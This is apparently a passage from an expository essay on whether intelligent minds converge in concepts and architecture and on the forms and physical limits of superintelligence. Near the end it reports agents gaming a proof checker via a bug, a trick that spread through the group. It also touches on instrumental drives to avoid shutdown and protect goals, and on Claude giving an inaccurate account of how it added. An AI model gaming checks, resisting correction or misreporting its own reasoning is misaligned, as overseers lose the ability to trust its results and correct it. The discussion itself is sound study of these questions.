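Reversing a chess program's goal, for example, leaves its concepts and architecture unchanged.

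### Crows and apes

Crows and apes last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, long before either lineage had a large brain. Most of an ape's cerebral cortex has six layers. Birds have no such cortex, and most neurons in the corresponding region, the pallium, lie in clusters. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but its neurons are small and tightly packed. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the raven's pallium, roughly as many as some monkeys with much larger brains have in their cortex.

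In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a particular tool. They took the box away and later let the birds choose from a tray of objects. The ravens usually chose the tool, though it was useless until the box returned. They also learned to save a token that they could trade for food, and they still did well after delays of up to 17 hours. Great apes had performed about as well in similar experiments.

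Different kinds of thinking can produce the same behaviour. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a simple learner that never looks ahead and only attaches value to objects that have led to food. It reproduced much of what the ravens and apes had done, so the animals may not have planned in the human sense.

Crow and ape brains are also less independent than they look, because both inherited the same types of neuron and an early version of the pallium from a common ancestor. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in the sensory areas of pigeon and owl brains cross at right angles, much as they do in the mammalian cortex. This arrangement may have evolved twice or been inherited from the common ancestor. Crows are therefore good evidence that abilities like those of apes do not require a six-layered cortex, but weaker evidence that intelligence requires brains to be organised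 in one particular way.

### Concepts that the world might supply

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the alignment researcher Wentworth (2021) proposed that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". The hypothesis is that the physical world can be summarised well, because only a small part of the information about a system matters far away from it, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

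A tank of gas contains a huge number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but someone outside can predict whether the tank will burst from little more than the pressure and the strength of the walls. The details of each collision cancel out within a short distance, so any mind that has to deal with the tank has a reason to learn the concept of pressure. Similarly, a mind that deals with forests can save a lot of effort by treating a tree as one object instead of tracking every cell.

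If the hypothesis is correct, people could refer to a tree or a person and expect an AI to have a similar concept, which would make it much easier to specify what the AI should do. Wentworth hoped to test the hypothesis with an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the natural concepts in any environment and put them in a standard format.

One objection is that even humans, whose brains are nearly the same, divide the world differently. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. This counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every mind draws every boundary in the same place, but less against a weaker version. English speakers can easily see the difference between the two blues, and no language has a basic word for a grouping as arbitrary as the left halves of dogs.

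A more serious problem is that which summary is useful depends on a mind's size and what it needs to do. A bacterium is small enough for individual molecular collisions to push it around, so pressure alone would be a poor guide to what happens to it. Minds that live at the human scale may share concepts that a much smaller, larger or faster mind would have little use for. A mind can also share a concept without caring about it. For example, an AI could know exactly what a promise is and still break every promise it makes.

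### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about existing AI. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as models learn only from photographs and sentences.

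They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which keeps large models from each fitting the data in its own complicated way.

Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain models that learn which things occur together will then represent the similarity of two events a and b, up to a constant, as

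log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If forks and knives each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they appear together five times as often as they would by chance (0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 5). If pictures and captions corresponded exactly, this ratio would be the same for a model that sees the scenes and a model that reads about them, so both would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not correspond exactly, because a photograph cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech" and no caption contains everything visible in an eclipse.

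A model represents each input as a long list of numbers. These lists cannot be compared directly between models, because they differ in length and the numbers have different meanings, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model represents similarly. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then did the same for its caption, using a language model. If three of the ten images are paired with three of the ten captions, the score for that image is 0.3. The average score over all images is the two models' neighbour overlap.

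Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more like one another. But the highest overlap between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a major difference.

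### Correcting the measure

Larger models can seem more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. Some similarity measures give unrelated representations higher scores when each representation contains more numbers. Researchers also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with more layers therefore have more chances of a lucky match, with 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

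Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer belonged to their images, then searching for the best match again. They set a threshold c that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and corrected each raw score s to (s − c) / (1 − c), or to zero if s was below c. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of large models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.077, so after correction the large models are less alike than the small ones.

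They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent them.

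*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures are global and use exact distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 items with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that two models' networks share. This overlap also grew with model size.

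The agreement between models weakened when You et al. required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. At one setting, where a link 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for about 39% of its full value, 35% of the original agreement remained. At a setting ten times stricter, 5.5% remained. Some decline is inevitable under a stricter test, but larger models also lost much of their advantage over smaller ones, which is more informative.

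### Whether the agreement is fine or coarse

The 1,024 images may also be too few. In a small collection, two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more images and captions. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model could now find another car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. Both choices are sensible, but the two models no longer pick the same neighbour.

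| Test by Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Overlap of the single nearest neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The overlap remained stable when they compared the nearest 1% of items, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000, and two models can agree on a group that large by agreeing on broad categories. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so models of the same type represent fine detail consistently, but vision and language models organise it differently. Lengthening the captions to as many as 500 words narrowed the difference at first, but the improvement levelled off after 100 to 250 words.

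Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether newer ones continued the 2024 trend. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were not correspondingly more similar to vision models. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. The researchers varied the language models far more than the vision models, so improving both together might produce a different result.

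In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies disagree largely because they use criteria of different strength. If two models have identical distances between all items, each item must have the same neighbours in both, but models can share neighbours and still have very different distances. Huh and colleagues made a claim about the strong criterion but gave evidence for a weak one.

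The corrections also have problems. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by You and colleagues' networks connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so a measure meant to be global mostly repeats a local one. They also found that correcting the best match over all layers can remove too much. In one family of language models, this changed the correlation between model size and overall similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend did not reverse when they compared fixed layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge in their overall structure, and they attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to measuring at a finer scale.

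That last point is not enough to support the strong hypothesis, because models with the same representation would agree at every scale. The evidence so far indicates that models share broad categories, but not that they represent reality in the same way.

### A workspace in a language model

The comparisons of neighbours concern what models represent, not how they use that information. Global workspace theory, an influential account of how the brain uses information, describes many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and share a small workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to the other processes, so a person can report it and reason with it.

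In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how small changes in the model's internal numbers would affect the words it produces then or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave them, for each word in the vocabulary, an internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers call the combinations of them the "J-space".

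In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still spoke fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Like the contents of the brain's workspace, those of the J-space could also be called up on instruction and used for many different tasks.

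Gurnee and colleagues chose these patterns because the model can put them into words, so its ability to report them is unsurprising. The other properties are better evidence, because the method did not guarantee them. The architectures also differ. The brain's workspace relies on signals that circulate in loops, whereas the model's information passes through its layers in one direction. The model has no clearly separate specialised processes, and it is unclear whether information enters its workspace as abruptly as in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the two workspaces function similarly, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

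A shared workspace could be useful to any complex mind, because one process can store a result there once and many others can use it. But Claude is a poor test of that idea, because it learned from people.

### Why language models are a biased sample

Language models learn by predicting text that humans wrote, which uses human categories and often describes people's conscious thoughts. A model that predicts this text well may acquire human concepts, and perhaps something like a workspace, even if other kinds of mind would have neither. Image models also depend on human choices, because people decide what to photograph and usually photograph things at a human scale. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement between vision and language models unsurprising because their internet data overlaps so much.

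One of Huh and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. CLIP, a vision model that learns from images with captions, resembled language models more than other vision models did, and further training to classify images reduced the similarity. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble humans, and that available hardware favours certain designs. Existing systems could therefore be similar even if very different ones would work just as well.

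Researchers would have to vary either human influence or the world, and hold the other fixed, to learn which one makes models' concepts resemble human ones. They could train models on data with little human selection, such as continuous recordings from radar, sonar or chemical sensors, and check whether concepts like "object" and "animal" still appear. If the resemblance comes from human text, it should fade as researchers remove that text's influence. They could also train models in simulated worlds with different physical laws. If the world supplies the concepts, the models should develop ones that suit the new laws instead of human ones.

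Game programs come closest to such a test. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself. Its developers at DeepMind reported that it rediscovered much of what human players know, but it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, only late in training. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that human chess concepts such as king safety could be read from the internal numbers of AlphaZero, which had also learned only from self-play. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and four grandmasters solved related positions better after studying those ideas.

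These results are good evidence that a task can make very different learners form some of the same concepts. They also suggest that humans find only some of the useful concepts, and not in a fixed order. But a board game is a very small domain with exact rules that people invented, so it is uncertain how far these findings extend to concepts such as "person" or "fairness".

### The same answer by a different route

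Even a model trained on human text can solve a problem in an unhuman way. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. At school, children add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model instead used two paths at the same time:

- One path estimated the size of the answer, at roughly 92.
- The other worked out only the last digit. It recognised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

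Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum to pick out the right one. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add separately. People also give confident but wrong accounts of their own thinking, so a false explanation alone doesn't make a mind alien. But the example shows that humanlike answers and explanations are not good evidence that a model uses a human method.

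Differences in method become visible when they cause errors that no human would make. Language models in 2024 often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", although they could write whole essays, because they receive text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. A competent amateur would see the danger. Until then, KataGo's strength had given little reason to suspect that it judged such positions differently from people.

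### How much convergence to expect

Convergence of goals has the least evidence. Crows and apes both look for food, mates and safety, but so do animals with very little intelligence, because natural selection favours those goals in nearly every species. Language models mostly try to be helpful because companies train them to be. Neither case suggests that intelligence itself leads to particular final goals, and the orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that it does.

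Capable minds are more likely to converge on means than on final goals. Bostrom argues that minds with very different final goals would often have the same reasons to keep running, acquire resources and protect their goals from change, since these help with almost any long-term project. This is plausible for a mind that plans far ahead and understands its own situation, but it does not apply to a chess program, which evaluates only moves on the board and so has no reason to avoid being switched off.

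The support for the idea that capable minds end up behaving alike is strong where a problem has one right answer, and much weaker elsewhere. All competent minds will agree that 36 + 59 is 95, but the Go program KataGo and a human expert can choose equally good moves in thousands of positions and still disagree about an obvious danger.

Moderate evidence suggests that capable minds form similar concepts. Vision and language models share broad categories, and programs that learned games without human examples rediscovered some human ideas about them. The agreement does not extend to fine detail, and part of it probably comes from training on human data.

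The evidence that capable minds share an internal architecture is weak. Crows are intelligent without a six-layered cortex, and Claude's apparent workspace lacks the brain's loops. At most, capable minds seem likely to divide work among their parts in similar ways. An AI that shares our concepts of people, trees and promises may therefore reason about them in unfamiliar ways, and we can't infer what it wants from the concepts it uses.

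## How a mind could exceed human ability, and what limits it

A mind that works in unfamiliar ways may be no more capable than a human one. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms that superhuman ability could take:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

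*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones.

Computers have several advantages over brains, and Genewein and colleagues expect all of them to grow with computing power. Each advantage mainly supports one of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence.

| Advantage of a digital mind | What it allows | Form it mainly supports |
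|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | taking in several books within seconds | speed |
| Fast internal processing | more steps of thought per second | speed |
| Independence from one machine | moving to a faster or more efficient computer | speed |
| Exact copying | starting, pausing and restoring copies, memories included | collective |
| Sharing of experience | many copies learning from what each one has done | collective |
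| Large working memory | keeping far more in mind at once than a person can | quality |

Digital minds have disadvantages too. Analogue hardware, such as the brain, could in principle use less energy, and a digital machine has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world.

### Speed

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at up to a few hundred metres per second, while light travels at 300 million, about a million times faster. AI Impacts cites both comparisons, which come from Bostrom's book.

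A processor cycle does much less than the firing of a neuron, though. One neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, and a computer needs many cycles to imitate that. Comparing finished systems is more realistic. A language model that writes 75 words a second is about 30 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute, which is a large lead but far less than ten million. The component speeds only suggest how much room for improvement there may be.

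If a mind ran a million times faster than a person, a sentence that took someone three seconds to say would seem to it to take 35 days. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope with the slow outside world by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Neither would help with work that depends on the outside world.

Suppose a research project takes nine years of thinking and one year of physical experiments that nobody can speed up. Faster thinking shortens only the nine years.

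| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Whole project | Project speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 9 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times human | 11 months | 1.9 years | 5.3 |
| 100 times human | 33 days | 1.09 years | 9.2 |
| 1 million times human | 5 minutes | 1 year | just under 10 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the time goes to steps that do not get faster, and everything else gets s times faster, then

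speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s).

However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/p. The limit is tenfold when experiments take 10% of the time and twofold when they take half. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an ASI should have a tenfold speed-up over human research fields, so even infinitely fast thinking would only just meet their standard on a project where experiments take 10% of the time.

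The share p can change. A mind with plenty of time to think could choose more informative experiments, and if it needed half as many, the limit would rise from ten to twenty. It could also run experiments in parallel, as long as none depended on the result of another. Simulations could replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace them all. Some measurements also take a fixed time by definition, such as counting how many patients survive for five years after a treatment.

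### Copying and pooling

Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can make another by copying a file, and the copy starts with everything the original has learned. The owner can also pause the copies when there is no work and restart them later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many copies after about 15 months.

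Copies can also pool what they learn. A neural network learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its units. Each copy can calculate how its own experience should change those connections, and all the copies can then apply the average. If 10,000 copies work for a day, together they gain about 27 years of experience. If most of them have seen the same things, they learn less than one copy would from 27 varied years. Recordings of what another agent did may also not be enough for learning to make decisions. For example, a recording of a driver braking may not show what made the driver brake.

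Coordination gets harder as a group grows. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Human organisations deal with this through layers of managers, who pass on summaries and lose information at every step. Genewein and colleagues think AI organisations might need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee.

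Making a mind faster helps more than adding minds when a task is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. The guide argues that a fast mind can therefore do anything a comparable collective can, by doing the parts one after another. But buying a thousand more chips is usually much easier than making one chip a thousand times faster, so engineers may have to rely on many minds working at once anyway.

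### When many agents outperform one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of up to four in 260 set-ups. The agents were language models that act in steps and use tools. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less computing to use. The table gives the average success rate of the single agents and of the best type of team for each task.

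| Task | Single agent | Best type of team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third examines operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. Teams split this work into unnecessary subtasks and used much of their budget on messages. The worst type of team succeeded 17% of the time.

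Averaged over all tasks and types of team, working in teams lowered agents' performance by 0.3%. Extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task set. By one measure, based on the agents' working records, mistakes multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but about fourfold when a coordinating agent reviewed them. The difference in final error rates was much smaller.

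Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why messages can be costly. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the amount of information one thing contains about another. A summary of ten documents cannot reveal more about the answer than the documents do. In their experiments on questions that require several linked facts, a single agent matched or beat five types of team with the same allowance for reasoning, except when the allowance was too small for any useful reasoning.

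The inequality assumes that the single agent makes full use of the information it has. Tran and Kiela point out that real models often lose track of details in long texts, so a team that divides the text might do better. The argument also assumes that all the information starts in one place. A team that searches different parts of the world at once can collect information that no single agent would have time to find.

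This may explain the large advantage Anthropic found in 2025 on its internal tests of research tasks, where a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents directed by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The group did especially well on broad searches, such as identifying the board members of many companies. It could also use much more computing power, and Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's own view that this accounts for much of the advantage.

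Newer models show a similar pattern in programming. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) finds that agents working in parallel bring a small gain at several times the cost, and that a single agent can recover part of that gain by checking its own work or starting with a fresh context. But on three hard tasks with up to 20 hours of agent time, the team overtook the single agent late in the run at equal cost, unless the team's code broke. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when all agents ran on the same older model, their accuracy on reasoning tasks rose and then fell sharply as more agents joined.

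Equal computing budgets are the right condition for testing whether teamwork itself helps, but they leave out the main attraction of a large collective, its ability to use far more computing power at once than one agent can. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models soon stop improving with more time to think. Beyond that point, extra agents may be the only way to use extra computing power. These experiments used small teams, so they provide little evidence about a collective of a million agents.

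### Copies that share their errors

Groups of people often judge better than individuals because their mistakes partly cancel out. If 15 people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 99.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

AI models are closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

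Forecasts have the same problem. The average of n forecasts with equally large errors that correlate at r is as accurate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. This number can never exceed 1/r. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies correlated at 0.77 on average, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million such models would be worth 1.3. The same paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, a large crowd is worth five independent forecasters. Identical copies of one model would probably share even more errors, although their owner could make them differ somewhat by giving them different information.

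Shared errors matter less when somebody can check the answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, but voting was not enough to identify which one. A program can check a formal mathematical proof, so a collective needs only one correct attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof.

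The checker then becomes the weak point, and agents that share methods quickly spread bad ones as easily as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

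### Quality

Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee would still be unable to learn algebra if it thought faster or had more companions. He also compares people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Someone with face blindness has to work out who a friend is from other clues, while most people recognize the face directly. A better mind might see the flaw in a long proof just as directly.

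A mind could exceed human ability by having a larger working memory. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues found that people could interpret graphs in which up to four variables affected one another, but did no better than chance with five. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, and twenty have about a million. Scientists can use paper and computers to keep track of the combinations, but they may miss a pattern that they could see only by considering all twenty variables together.

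A mind could also exceed human ability through new kinds of perception or representation. Human vision turns light into objects without conscious effort because the brain has specialised machinery for it. A digital mind could have equally powerful machinery for subjects that people have to reason through slowly, such as computer code or protein folding. A better representation can make a hard task easy even if the mind works no faster. Multiplication, for example, is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman numerals.

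Chess allows a rough comparison of good judgement and speed. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five for each player) means considering 35¹⁰, or about 3 million billion, sequences. A player who could reliably pick out the three best moves in each position would need to consider only 3¹⁰ = 59,049, nearly 50 billion times fewer. A player without this judgement who became ten million times faster could look only four or five moves further ahead. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute breakthroughs in AI to more efficient search as well as more computing power.

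The example also shows why quality is hard to define. Both players are looking for good moves, but they differ in how efficiently they find them, which might or might not count as thinking that is better in kind. We know what it means to make a mind ten times faster or to run ten copies of it, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that nobody knows how to multiply quality by a particular factor.

General superhuman intelligence is hard to test for. Examiners can set only problems they can formulate, and they usually need to be able to recognise the right answer. If a machine solves a problem that no human has solved, it may have a new kind of ability, or it may have searched faster or remembered more. If the examiners can't make sense of its answer, the answer may be wrong. Genewein and colleagues regard the design of a practical test as an unsolved problem.

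### Narrow channels and borrowed concepts

Large memory and fast communication might make a mind worse at some kinds of thinking. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep models of the world partly because they communicate so slowly. By one estimate, speech in any language conveys about 39 bits per second. Reciting one gigabyte at that rate would take six and a half years, while a fast internet connection transfers it in eight seconds. People therefore must compress what they know into concepts such as "debt" or "infection", and guess what their listeners already understand. A machine that can send the raw data has less need for such concepts and may never form them.

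However, limited storage, like slow communication, can force a mind to compress information. A neural network that learns from more data than it can store has to find general patterns. Engineers could also make AI agents communicate through a narrow channel if that helped. Lawrence's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that more bandwidth always makes a mind better, but not a strong reason to expect that machines cannot form abstractions.

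Existing models use human abstractions because they learn from human writing. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, worries that the models may be unable to go beyond these abstractions, a limit he calls the abstraction barrier. On this view, current models are good at recombining concepts that people have already extracted from the world, but lack a way to discover fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge in that text. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

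The thought experiment is less decisive than it seems, because no person of that time could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new instruments and experiments to get from Newton to Einstein. A fair comparison would let the model make observations and develop its ideas over many generations. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves did form useful concepts that human experts lacked. But those games are small worlds with exact rules and instant feedback.

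In 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts written by one of its models, many with proofs that a computer can check. A new theorem can follow from existing concepts, so these results are better evidence that the model can recombine ideas than that it can invent something like calculus.

If the barrier is real, it would limit single systems more than collectives. Genewein and colleagues suggest that many fast copies of a human-level system could still outperform human organisations. But new concepts about nature have to be tested by experiment, so the copies could find them only as fast as they could run the experiments.

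### Limits on every mind

Some limits apply to any mind, however clever its design. Genewein and colleagues list several from physics, mathematics and the theory of computation.

Signals moving at the speed of light could make a computer mind larger or faster than a brain, but the larger it is, the longer signals take to cross it. A signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses 10 centimetres of brain in one millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer 300 kilometres wide could exchange signals between its ends as quickly as a brain does. For signals to cross a million times faster, the computer could be no more than 30 centimetres wide.

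**Computational complexity.** For some problems, the best known exact methods take about twice as many steps whenever the problem grows by one item. A computer a million times faster can then handle only 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. But this growth rate usually describes the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many places is a hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. Approximate answers are often easier to find. Chess programs, for example, play superbly but not perfectly.

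**Undecidability.** Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this limit applies to a superintelligence too. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A superintelligence could still settle many particular cases that people cannot.

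In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead any mind can predict. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a billion times more precise extend it by about 60. Real forecasts would gain less, because errors at small scales grow faster. A mind can still design better flood defences without being able to predict a storm months ahead.

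Missing data limits even a superintelligent mind, because thinking cannot decide between two explanations that fit all the available evidence equally well. If a letter burned two centuries ago and left no trace of its contents, no amount of intelligence will recover them. The same limit applies to AIXI, the theoretical agent that sets the formal ceiling on how much an agent can learn from its data.

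### How far the brain is from Landauer's bound

Physics also sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A comparison with the brain needs some assumptions. Suppose that the brain uses 20 watts, that it has 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), and that each synapse passes on one signal per second on average. If each signal counts as one operation that erases one bit, the brain uses

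20 / 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation,

which is about 70 million times Landauer's bound.

This estimate is very rough. If synapses pass on ten times as many signals, the ratio falls to 7 million, and if they pass on a tenth as many, it rises to 700 million. Counting each signal as the erasure of 100 bits instead of one would lower the original figure to 700,000. The 20 watts also include energy that brain cells need to stay alive. But even if several of these assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten, the brain is probably still far above the bound.

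Engineers should not expect to gain the whole factor of 70 million, because computing quickly and reliably takes much more than the minimum energy. Today's chips are not obviously closer to the bound than the brain is. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each simple arithmetic operation at full speed, though such an operation is not equivalent to a signal at a synapse. Landauer's bound also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased very little could in principle use less energy than the bound suggests. Energy will limit what people can afford to build, but there is no sign that Landauer's bound limits minds to near human ability.

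### How steeply returns diminish

Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence with a supernova to show that something can be bounded without being small. The calculation for Landauer's bound supports him. But even if the physical limit is distant, extra intelligence might not be worth much, because each improvement could achieve less than the one before.

The philosopher David Thorstad defends a version of this view in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that ideas become harder to find and that progress runs into bottlenecks, so AI systems that improve themselves would probably not keep improving at an accelerating rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They also argue that AI has little room to surpass trained people at some tasks. For example, much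 of the remaining error in forecasting political events may come from chance rather than poor thinking.

Human science provides some evidence of diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that keeping up the steady improvement of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, though such counts depend heavily on what people consider significant.

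The participants disagreed about the cause. One blamed organisation, arguing that scientists cannot read or even notice most of what their colleagues discover. Another thought earlier researchers had already done the easy work. He had studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first important experiments needed little more than a flake of it and a few wires, but later ones required researchers to stack several perfectly clean sheets and attach wires at exact positions.

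If poor organisation is the main problem, AI systems that share everything they learn could avoid much of it, but if the easy discoveries are gone, they face the same difficulty as people. Genewein and colleagues reply that the number of artificial researchers might grow 18-fold in little more than a year, whereas the same growth in human researchers took decades. This is a good answer where a shortage of thinking limits progress, but more researchers would not speed up work that has to wait for experiments to finish.

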